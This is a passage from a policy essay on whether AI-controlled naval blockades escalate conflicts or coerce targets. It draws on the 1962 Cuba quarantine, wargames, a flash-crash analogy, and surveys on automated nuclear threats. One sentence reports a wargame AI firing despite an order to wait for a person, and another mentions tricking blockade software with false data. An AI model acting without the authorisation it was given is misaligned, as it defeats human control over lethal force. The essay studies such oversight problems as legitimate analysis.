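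A navy could directly measure how often its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether their screeners notice. A fleet could add a few test flags based on flawed evidence to the reviewers' queue, and cancel any boarding they approved before the boarding party left the ship. It would also have to add some well-founded flags to find out whether reviewers were rejecting everything. After a few months, the commander would know whether reviewers were catching 80 per cent of the machine's mistakes or 30 per cent.

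## Do machine-speed responses make a confrontation at sea harder to stop?

A navy can apologise for boarding the wrong ship if nobody has fired, but a confrontation is harder to stop once two fleets are responding to each other, because each response gives the other side a reason for the next. No public record describes a crisis between two fleets run by AI, so the evidence comes from the human-run quarantine of Cuba in 1962, wargames, and a comparison with the stock market. This evidence suggests that speed itself is a problem at only a few moments, mainly when a missile may be about to hit a ship. At most other stages governments have hours or days to decide, and the danger is that they automate those stages anyway.

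### How a boarding turns into a battle

Strategists call escalation inadvertent when a conflict grows through steps that neither side meant to widen it. For example, a frigate might turn on its targeting radar to protect itself, and the ship opposite might take this for the start of an attack. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, distinguishes inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, which starts with something nobody intended at all. An example would be a fault that makes a patrol drone fire on a tanker.

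Suppose a tanker is 36 nautical miles from a blockaded port, travelling at 12 knots, when a cutter orders it to stop and the tanker's captain refuses. The cutter's crew has three hours before the tanker arrives. They can hail it again, ask headquarters what to do, or follow it. If they fire at the engines and kill a sailor, the blockaded government or an ally may send a frigate to escort the next tanker. The frigate would take a day or more to arrive, and ministers on both sides can talk during that time.

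There is less time to react when the frigate meets the warships behind the cutter. The frigate tracks them by radar, jams their sensors and sends up a drone to look beyond the horizon. These steps protect the frigate, but a ship preparing to attack would take them too. If the blockading fleet's defences shoot down the drone, software on the frigate may classify the interceptor as a missile aimed at the ship. A real anti-ship missile fired from 15 nautical miles away, flying just below the speed of sound, would arrive in about a minute and a half, so neither captain can wait long to find out whether the other is attacking.

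For this reason, navies have fitted ships with automatic defences for decades. Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020, considers such defences less worrying than fast offensive weapons, although they might mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat. Human supervision doesn't remove that risk. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites two incidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft with people in the loop. The automation had contributed to the operators misunderstanding what the system was doing.

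Human delay can do most to slow a conflict before the fleets meet and after the first exchange of fire, when governments decide whether to retaliate. Those decisions affect how far the conflict escalates. At the launch of CSIS's wargames on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, recorded in *Report Launch*, one of the organisers described actions ranging from coast guard boardings to attacks on American ships and Japan. A government that automated its reprisals would give up time to decide, even though no incoming missile required an immediate response.

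### Cuba, 1962

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy programs American warships to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to break the quarantine of Cuba. Horowitz doubts that leaders would give up their freedom to decide in this way, and Kennedy's actual decisions show how much such a program would have had to anticipate.

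The US quarantine of Cuba took effect on the morning of 24 October 1962. Kennedy and a small group of advisers decided which ships the navy would stop and when. They believed that two Soviet ships and a submarine were close to the quarantine line, and the aircraft carrier Essex was preparing to intercept. When a report came in that some Soviet ships had stopped or turned back, Kennedy told the navy to give them time to turn back. The report was about a day late. The historian Michael Dobbs later found that one of the two ships, the Kimovsk, had turned round the day before and was hundreds of miles from the Essex.

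On the 25th Kennedy let a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, sail on to Cuba after a destroyer had hailed it. He also let an East German passenger liner through. The first ship the navy boarded, on the 26th, was the Marucla, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote that the president picked it to show he would enforce the quarantine without humiliating Moscow by boarding a Soviet ship. The boarding party found no weapons and let the freighter go.

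The navy disliked this supervision. By most accounts, on the evening of the 24th Defence Secretary Robert McNamara asked the navy's chief, Admiral George Anderson, what his ships would do if a Soviet vessel refused to stop. Anderson pointed to the manual of naval regulations. McNamara replied that the aim was to send a message to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and that nobody was to fire without permission. The two men were arguing over whether standing instructions were enough, though they later remembered the exchange differently.

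On 23 October, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, the air force would bomb the site that fired it. On the 27th, Soviet officers shot down a U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Kennedy held off the reprisal. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles from Cuba.

The hunt for Soviet submarines relied more on routine. Four diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. The US Navy's procedure was to drop small practice charges as a signal to surface. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine captains apparently never received it. On the 27th, destroyers used the charges against the submarine B-59, whose exhausted crew was working in extreme heat and couldn't reach Moscow. According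 to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and told his men to ready the nuclear torpedo, until other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him. Other Soviet veterans doubt that he came so close to using it. B-59 surfaced that night, and two more submarines surfaced under American watch within four days.

A machine would have needed instructions for each of these moments. All but the last two instructions below are invented, but a sensible officer could have written any of them.

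| Moment | Standing instruction | What a machine following it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ships thought to be near the line | Go out and intercept any suspected missile carrier | Chased a ship that was already going home |
| The Bucharest | Search every Soviet ship | Boarded a tanker with nothing forbidden on board |
| The Marucla | Board the ships most likely to carry weapons | Ignored the Marucla and chosen a Soviet ship |
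| B-59 | Signal with practice charges until the submarine surfaces | Much the same as the destroyers did |
| Loss of the U-2 | Bomb the site that fired | Bombed Soviet troops the day before Khrushchev gave way |

Better instructions would have avoided some of these results. A rule exempting petroleum would have let the Bucharest pass, and a system that combined ship positions quickly might have shown Kennedy on the 23rd that the Kimovsk had turned. But Kennedy was still working out what he wanted. On Tuesday he expected to retaliate if an aircraft was lost, but when one was lost on Saturday, he thought he might get a settlement. A machine that correctly followed Tuesday's instruction would still have retaliated on Saturday.

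The submarine hunt came closer than any other part of the quarantine to running on standing instructions, and it produced the most frightening moment at sea, although people were in charge on both sides. Heat and fear would not have affected software on B-59, and it could not have fired if it had needed a code from Moscow. But if it had been instructed to use its weapons when under attack and out of contact, it might well have fired, because the explosions around the hull would have counted as an attack.

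Leaders in this crisis repeatedly used hours of delay to depart from a plan. But this is one case, it ended well, and much of the record comes from participants who had reasons to praise their own restraint, so it can't show that human control usually prevents a war.

### A wargame with AI on every side

RAND, an American research organisation, tested machine decisions in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. In the scenario, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous forces. The game included a blockade, which an AI system directed, according to Fukuda's retelling.

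The game began with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. American and Japanese warships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to operate autonomously, while China watched. China then responded by having its AI send one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move baffled the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.

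China then used submarines and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this intolerable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the fleets around the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The allies withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

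RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems among the causes of inadvertent escalation in the game, but the sequence of moves points at least as strongly to the difficulty of interpreting a machine's actions. Governments would have had time to consider each step that widened the conflict, from the blockade to the sinking of the submarine, and the missile defences that could act in seconds did no harm during the exercise. The Americans misread the blockade because they couldn't work out the objective of the machine behind it. With a human commander, they could at least have considered what a person in that position might want.

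The uncrewed targets caused a second misunderstanding. China may have thought it was taking little risk by destroying a cargo ship and aircraft with nobody on board. Its opponents tolerated the loss of the cargo ship but responded to the loss of the aircraft by killing a crew. Wong recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", although her team had speculated about a world in which robots destroyed only each other and nobody cared.

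RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as was mostly the case for the United States and Japan. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as was mostly the case for China. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting throughout the game while China chose when to escalate. A navy under that pressure would be tempted to copy its opponent's arrangement.

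RAND found that crewed ships may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines need not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Players in wargames also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Raising a fleet's autonomy in a crisis therefore sends a message, but it also removes people from decisions just when an opponent is most likely to misread the next move.

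This was a single game, and other players might have produced a different outcome. An article in War on the Rocks points out that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in the players' reasoning. The players' bafflement over the one-ship blockade is therefore useful evidence, much stronger than the order in which the ships sank.

### After a machine fires by mistake

Between August 2023 and November 2024, Jacquelyn Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas ran *AI Gone Awry*, a set of crisis games at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which players act as senior officials advising the American president. The games begin with a confrontation like the ones a blockade produces. In the players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), an American carrier group is near Taiwan among Chinese coast guard ships and maritime militia, which are fishing boats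 that work for the state. Militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to a damaged destroyer and fire at a helicopter but miss. The American commander holds fire and asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group.

Lamparth and colleagues used a wargame to compare language models with 214 experts from government, the military, intelligence and universities, who played in 48 teams. In the game, an AI system can choose targets and fire by itself, or choose targets and leave the firing to a person. Players are told that full autonomy makes the system 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat, and that the president's priorities are to protect American lives, then the ships, and only then to avoid escalation. Some teams were told that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, others 95 to 99 per cent.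 The crew's training also varied.

Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. With 48 teams, the study could detect only a large effect, but the accuracy figures are far apart. If the carrier group had 300 encounters in three days, a system that was right 95 per cent of the time would misjudge 15, and one that was right 70 per cent of the time would misjudge 90. Officials who gave both systems the same authority would be accepting a much greater risk with the second.

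In the second round, the president has switched on the system regardless of the players' advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the network opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy casualties. In half of the game's versions, China then moves to control the sea and air around Taiwan. In the other half, it protests and announces exercises, but its boats leave the carrier group alone. This difference did change the teams' responses, so even after the machine's mistake, players still paid attention to what the other government seemed to want, which is somewhat reassuring.

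Lamparth and colleagues also found that 94 per cent of teams that had been aggressive in the first round were aggressive again in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that had leaned towards de-escalation. These figures look worse than they are because the responses scored as aggressive include "defend", "preserve status quo/deter" and an order for people to choose the targets and fire.

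Keating played a later version in Washington, in which teams advised China's president. Every team kept a person in charge of firing, even as the crisis grew worse. The script still required the system to fire and kill Americans, so the games can't show how often a machine would fire by mistake or whether a human check would stop it. They also don't pit one side's software against the other's. They test what governments do in the days after an accident, but in a blockade governments may not have that long. If an escort's software had answered the destroyer's fire within seconds, a battle would have begun before the officials met.

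### Why machines might calm a crisis

A government can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, because there are no funerals, no prisoners and no rescue mission that might itself turn into a fight. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played through crises in which the other side shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they escalated less after losing the drone.

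This result fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off shortly before they were due. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board, though he also cited the number of Iranians the strikes would probably kill.

A blockading navy can send uncrewed boats, but most merchant ships still carry sailors. If a patrol drone rams a freighter, one side loses equipment and the other may lose people. Lin-Greenberg's finding therefore suggests restraint by the blockading government but is little guide to how its target would respond. Uncrewed boats can also make clashes more frequent, as Sacks warns that removing crews lowers the political barriers to risky operations. Suppose a navy has 10 clashes a month and each has a 10 per cent chance of provoking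 a reprisal, for an average of one reprisal a month. If uncrewed boats halve the chance but triple the number of clashes, the average rises to 1.5.

An uncrewed boat has no one aboard to protect, so its owner can order it to take the first hit without shooting back. No captain could comfortably give that order on a ship full of people. This restraint may be the most useful thing automation could offer a blockading navy that wants to avoid a battle, but the navy has to choose it, since it could also program the same boat to fire at anything that comes within a mile.

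Advocates of military AI also expect it to reduce panic by reducing uncertainty. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes systems that constantly track what is happening at sea and so constrain an adversary before anyone fires. The late news of the Kimovsk's turn shows how useful such tracking could be. But Watson also credits these systems with shortening the time for decisions, which could cancel the benefit.

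People may also misread good information under stress. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software that compared the crew's reports with the system's data and raised an alarm could have helped, and so could a few more minutes to decide.

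Uncertainty about technology doesn't always push people into striking first. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) report on a wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to strike first, but vulnerability did encourage them to delegate authority in advance or to automate. CSIS's crisis game, described above, likewise found no significant change in strategy when players knew less about a rival's AI.

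Restraint by an AI system also carries a risk, because it may encourage an opponent to keep testing the system. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a simulated conflict over Taiwan, the players acting as China pushed harder against an AI-run American team, apparently because it seemed determined to avoid a confrontation. The human-run team sent escorts with ships running the Chinese blockade. The players on both sides were Americans, so this is weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

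### The stock market comparison

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. A large sale of futures contracts set off a cascade among trading programs responding to one another, and people made this "flash crash" worse by selling as well. In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that military AI could produce a similar cascade.

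The argument that machine-speed responses make a confrontation harder to stop rests on incentives as much as speed. In a falling market, each investor does better by selling, yet all of them do worse when everyone sells. Similarly, a ship's system designed only to win the engagement may calculate that firing first is better whatever the other ship does. Two such systems could start a battle that both governments wanted to avoid, without either system malfunctioning.

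The comparison is weaker when it comes to stopping the cascade. In 2010 a safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Regulators later introduced similar pauses, called circuit breakers, for individual shares. An exchange can impose a pause because every trader depends on it, but no authority can make two navies pause. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the strangest trades afterwards, whereas navies could not reverse the loss of a ship.

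Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs exist to trade and can do so thousands of times a second. A warship has a limited number of missiles, each missile takes time to arrive, and on most days of a blockade the ship's best option is to wait. A cascade at machine speed also requires both sides to automate. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons in response to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation.

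Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a treaty that would build circuit breakers into all military AI. The parties would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the types of weapon in use. If the measure rose too fast, every side would pause offensive action but continue surveillance. Brown and his colleagues recognise that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold. In a blockade, the target could also provoke a clash to trigger the pause and then sail its tankers through. Each navy would also have to believe that its rival's ships would stop.

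A navy could adopt a more modest safeguard on its own. It could let software shoot down incoming missiles but require a person's order before firing on any ship, and withdraw all other automatic permissions after the first exchange of fire. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that can pause an engagement when they detect risk factors. The navy would be slower to fire a second shot, but it would have a chance to find out what the first one was. It would also need a lock that the software can't bypass, because in Keating's game the system fired despite an order to wait for a person.

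Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who ran a wargame on uncrewed craft for CNAS, found that existing agreements on conduct at sea often don't fit them, according to Breaking Defense. Some require precautions that such craft can't take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. Like Horowitz, CNAS (2024) proposes an agreement on preventing incidents, though CNAS's would be between the United States and China. Without one, a captain who meets an uncrewed patrol boat on a collision course can't be sure that it will give way, or that anyone is watching who could intervene.

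## How targets read a threat that a machine controls

A captain who can't tell whether an uncrewed patrol boat will give way may decide to turn back. Governments could reason the same way, so according to the commitment argument, a threat is stronger when a machine controls it. But a government could also think the machine is a bluff, or expect it to malfunction whatever anyone does. The best evidence on how targets react comes from surveys about nuclear threats. Members of the British public found a threat more believable when it was automated. British politicians did not, but they were still less willing to defy it. There is no known experiment on a machine-run blockade.

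### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. In the story, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Putin then makes one of three threats:

- In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russia could detect them. He doesn't threaten to use nuclear weapons.
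- In the human-controlled version, he says that Russia will respond to any such attack by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin himself would decide whether to launch.
- In the automated version, he makes the same nuclear threat, but Russia's AI systems would launch the weapon by themselves once its early-warning systems detected the attack.

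The automated version applies the commitment argument to a threat that would ruin both sides. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the paper's later journal version, quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter on why people might believe a machine's threat: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

The first sample was 800 British adults, surveyed in September 2023. All of them read the ambiguous threat, then half read the human-controlled version and half read the automated one. After each reading, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

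In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey with about 1,060 other adults. They made the test harder by removing the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override. In October 2024 they surveyed a third sample, 117 Members of Parliament, with the milder wording. Because there were so few MPs, each read all three threats, with the two nuclear ones in random order.

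Naming nuclear weapons made a large difference by itself. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that the threat didn't cover. However, everyone read the ambiguous version first, so some of the change may come from being asked twice, with a worse scenario the second time.

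### What automation added

Comparing the two explicit threats isolates the effect of the machine. In the first sample, people who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. Twenty per cent of the automated group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the human-controlled group. Overall support for crossing it differed less, at between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups, so the machine mainly strengthened people's opposition. The other two samples reproduced only parts of this result.

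| Effect of automating an explicit threat | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Higher by 12.3 points | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | Lower by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Higher by over 13 points | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

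Automation didn't significantly weaken the threat in any sample. Only the public samples reliably found the automated threat more believable, and the second of them was not significantly more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz leave out these differences in their short account for War on the Rocks, which groups MPs with the public and says that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to give way.

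The MPs' answers deserve the most attention, because politicians are closer to the decision than the public is. A drop of nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. On the seven-point scale of support and opposition, the shift was 0.18 of a point, which is statistically significant but small, and giving way in a survey has no consequences for an MP. The MPs also read both versions, so they could see what had changed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which participants rarely adjusted their answers to suit the researchers, and point out that a wish to look consistent would have shrunk the difference.

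Oddly, the MPs were less willing to defy the machine-controlled threat, even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the survey tested. An MP might put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent in both cases but feel much less sure of that figure when a computer is in charge, partly because nobody can reason with a computer. That uncertainty would make it seem wiser to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down in the face of an unprecedented machine than in the face of another of Putin's threats.

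The political explanation would apply to a blockade better than the one about uncertainty. A blockaded government that wants to give in needs a reason to offer its public, and the claim that nobody on the other side can call off the boats might be enough. Uncertainty matters much less when the worst outcome is a sunk tanker than when it is a nuclear war.

Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that, even in the first sample, only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line came from the belief that Russia would carry out the threat. Fear of an accident is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

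Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear may help the coercing government, since a frightened target has more reason to comply. But complying protects the target only from the harm that defiance would bring, and the accident question was about a launch that happens *even if* NATO respects the line. In their first sample, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Putin by about 12 points and the perceived danger of obeying him by about 13, so obeying him seemed to give no more protection than before. The pattern was the same among the MPs, whose average gap between the two dangers was 12.2 points with Putin in control and 10.9 with the machine in control, although a change that small could easily be chance.

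People who became more opposed to crossing the line were therefore probably not comparing the two risks this way. They may have disliked adding any risk to one that already frightened them, or assumed that backing down would end the crisis and get the machine switched off. A blockaded government would have weeks to compare the risks, and would have to judge whether complying would stop the harm.

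### What the threat cost the coercer

Some drawbacks came from making an explicit nuclear threat and others from automating it. Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit threats made people in the first sample see Russia as more dangerous. They also led more people to want a significant rise in defence spending and fewer to want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons.

Automating the explicit threat didn't significantly change any of those three attitudes, although Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that it would. They suspect that attitudes couldn't change much more, because people who have just read a threat to fire a nuclear weapon at their country already see Russia as very dangerous. The only clear reaction against automation itself was the public's greater fear of an accident. The MPs didn't answer the questions about spending and disarmament, so the surveys can't show whether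 politicians would penalize the coercer in these ways.

A leader who already makes explicit threats might conclude from this that automating them has almost no downside. But leaders usually prefer vague threats, which leave them room to retreat, so a leader who went straight from a vague threat to an automated one would also take on the downsides of being explicit.

The drawbacks also appear more slowly than the benefits. A target cannot build anything with a larger defence budget in a crisis that lasts a few days, but in a blockade that lasts months it might buy anti-ship missiles or persuade allies to escort its tankers. A blockading government therefore has more reason to worry about the resentment it causes.

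### From a nuclear threat to a blockade

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional coercion to later research, and their surveys included no explicit conventional threat. Automation would probably strengthen the threat of a blockade less than it strengthens a nuclear threat.

A blockade is already under way, so its target mainly doubts that it will last and that the warships would really fire on a neutral ship. Software that nobody could call off might make the threat to fire more believable, but it does little to show that the blockade will last. Even if a machine intercepts every ship, the government can stop paying for fuel and repairs or recall the fleet, so the target can always hope to outlast the blockade.

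Automation also adds little to a blockade threat when it is most believable. Few people would find it strange that software sends a cutter to inspect a freighter, but they would believe the threat of inspection without the software. Automation would add more to a threat to sink a foreign tanker, because people would doubt that a government would order the sinking, but they would also doubt that it had let software make that decision. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a claim of automation to be less believable when the stakes are low, and for most governments a dispute over one cargo has lower stakes than an invasion.

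A target can test a blockade without losing much, which it can't do with a nuclear threat. Suppose the blockading government announces that software decides every interception and that nobody can grant exceptions. To use invented figures, the target gives this claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. It expects such software to stop 95 per cent of the ships that break the rule, and a fleet under human control to stop 60 per cent, because people make exceptions. If the fleet stops the first ship, the target should raise its estimate to 61 per cent, and after five ships in a row to 91 per cent. If the fleet lets the first ship through, the estimate should fall to 11 per cent. A single exception therefore lowers the estimate far more than a single interception raises it, even if the exception was caused by fog or a broken engine.

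If the target thought that human crews might be under equally strict orders, it would learn little from five boardings in a row about whether a machine or human crews were in charge, because both fleets would stop 95 per cent of the ships. It would still learn that the blockade was strict, and the blockading government may not need it to believe anything more.

### Evidence from conventional crises

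None of the conventional and maritime wargames described here compares a blockade under machine control with one under human control. The 26 games that CSIS ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan varied mainly in how far China escalated and how other countries responded. In a South China Sea game that Breaking Defense describes, both the United States and China had large fleets of uncrewed craft, which makes it hard to separate players' reactions to the machines from their reactions to the crisis. The closest thing to direct evidence is the one-ship blockade that baffled players in RAND's wargame, but that game had no human-run blockade for comparison.

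In a CSIS crisis game with 29 officials, players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI made 60 per cent of their first-round choices at the third of six levels of pressure, compared with 36 per cent for players who did know. CSIS interprets this as probing to find out what the rival could do. By the third round, after the rival had struck widely at both countries, the uninformed players chose a significantly harder conventional response, while the informed players kept to limited strikes and hoped to leave the rival a way out.

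This result counts against the first explanation of the MPs' answers, in which uncertainty about a machine makes politicians readier to back down. In the CSIS game, uncertainty was associated with hitting harder. Both could be true because the MPs could avoid a nuclear attack by holding back, while the players had already suffered attacks that came whatever they did. If that accounts for the difference, a machine-run threat would be most likely to make a target cautious before any shots are fired, and might provoke it afterwards. The CSIS players were also uncertain about how much the rival used AI in general, and nobody had told them that a machine controlled a particular threat.

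Informed players also discussed attacking the part of the rival's network that supports its decisions, or feeding it false information, to slow the crisis down. The two groups' choices of what to attack did not differ significantly, but a blockaded government would naturally consider such tactics. If it believes that software alone decides which ships may pass, it has less reason to send diplomats and more reason to look for ways to trick the software, such as getting it to mistake another vessel for a hospital ship.

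Threats made with uncrewed boats have a further weakness. *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University, reports that in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames, discussed earlier for their evidence of restraint, no team proposed a retaliatory strike after losing a drone, while every team did after losing a crewed aircraft. Those drones had remote pilots and did not run on AI, but a target could reasonably apply the lesson to any uncrewed boat. If the blockading government won't retaliate for lost boats, the target can sink them. So although automation can make a threat firmer by removing someone who might hesitate, it can also weaken the threat by removing the crew whose deaths would oblige their government to respond.

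### Proving that a machine is in charge

Participants in the Estonia surveys read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. This was sensible because Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare strong forms of both threats, but a real target would have to find this information out for itself. The automated threat was also easier to believe coming from Russia, which had built Perimeter and, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, had made no pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Targets would at first be less inclined to believe such a claim from a navy with no such history.

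Someone watching a cutter change course can't see whether an officer or a program gave the order, so a blockading government that says a program is in control has to make that claim believable in some other way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a demonstration of the system, a public announcement that would embarrass the leader if it proved false, or a private message to the target. A demonstration at sea could show that the software can pick out a ship and send a boat after it, but not that the same software will be running next week.

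Political scientists call a statement or action a costly signal when the sender will pay for it if the promise behind it proves false. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in a 2023 brief for CSET, sort such signals about AI into four kinds. Their examples mostly concern governments and companies that want to show responsibility, so applying them to a blockade takes some adaptation:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | A version for a machine-run blockade | Why the target might still doubt it |
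|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | The president announces that nobody can override the software | Officials could let a ship pass quietly |
| Sunk costs | At the start | The navy buys a fleet of uncrewed boats and the network to run them | People could still control the boats |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Neutral inspectors check the software's records every month | The government could expel the inspectors |
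| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning it back | The navy pays for a system whose reasoning outsiders can follow | The inspected system may not be the one in use |

The absence of an override is the hardest thing for a government to prove. To be believed, it must show that no password, spare transmitter or loyal engineer could stop the boats, but whoever installed the software can usually replace it. Unlike a driver in the game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, a navy can't visibly show that it has given up control.

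Opening the software to inspection would help, but CSET notes that transparency conflicts with security. An inspector who can confirm that the program makes no exceptions can also learn how it recognises forbidden cargo. If that knowledge reaches the target, its smugglers can use it to get through. A blockading government might therefore have to choose between making its threat credible and keeping the blockade effective.

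A claim of automation also reaches audiences other than the target. CSET warns that signals sent together can contradict one another, and this claim would contradict much of what governments now say. An American president who told a target that nobody could call off the boats would have to explain Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision. Openly breaking such a promise might impress the target because it would be embarrassing, but it would also alarm allies who had relied on it.

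A government could avoid the problem of proof by staying vague, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the claim needs only some chance of being true, and that vagueness lowers both the risk of escalation and the loss of face if nothing happens. In a blockade, vagueness might work better on shipowners than on the target government. An insurer doesn't need to know who controls a patrol boat to raise its price for a voyage. A small chance that the boat will fire without anyone's permission may be enough. The insurer would also charge neutral ships more, including those that the blockading government had promised to let through.

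### Who gets the blame

A target also has to interpret what goes wrong. If an uncrewed boat rams a trawler and kills its crew, the blockading government may call it a software fault, and the target's response will depend partly on whether its leaders and public accept that as an excuse.

Experiments differ on whether people blame an AI as much as a human for the same act. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blamed an AI agent about as much as a human or an organisation. The odd exception was that participants blamed the AI agent less when its action caused harm than when, by luck, it caused none. Stuart and Kneer suspect that this is related to people's wish to avoid cases in which nobody is responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews earlier research, most of which found that people blame AI more than simple machines such as vending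 machines but less than humans. In some studies, though, people forgave a person but not a machine for the same act.

The owner of a machine may escape some of the blame for what it does. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a laboratory game at a German university in which participants could do a task that affected somebody else or delegate it. When the task went wrong, participants who had delegated it to a machine received higher rewards than those who had done it themselves. When the helper was a machine, 41 of 73 participants delegated, compared with 35 of 76 when it was another person, a difference small enough to be chance.

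Results from a logic task played for a few euros may not carry over to a blockade in which a crew drowns. The target's leaders may also gain from blaming the other government, even if they privately believe a fault caused the deaths. Opinion in the country whose civilians died matters most here, but surveys on military AI mostly study other people. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, measured how far Americans blame the operators of a drone when a mistake kills civilians.

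Surveys suggest that error rates matter to people in several countries. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that a large sample of Americans based their attitudes to autonomous weapons partly on whether they thought such weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about targeting mistakes. This is some reason to think the British public's fear of accidents isn't peculiar to Britain, although these surveys asked about support for using such weapons, not about facing them.

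A blockading government that had tried to gain leverage from automation would find it especially hard to blame a software fault. Its officials would have spent weeks telling the target that they had deliberately given up control of the boats. After the trawler sank, they would have to say they had never meant the boats to do that, and the target would remember that they had chosen to leave nobody able to stop the boats.

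## Why a blockade run by machines might fail to coerce

A blockade run by machines could fail even if its target takes the threat seriously, because a target that believes nobody can stop the blockading boats may also doubt that giving in would stop them. No government is known to have run such a blockade, so this argument rests on theory, the record of coercion by people, and the American blockade of Iranian ports in 2026.

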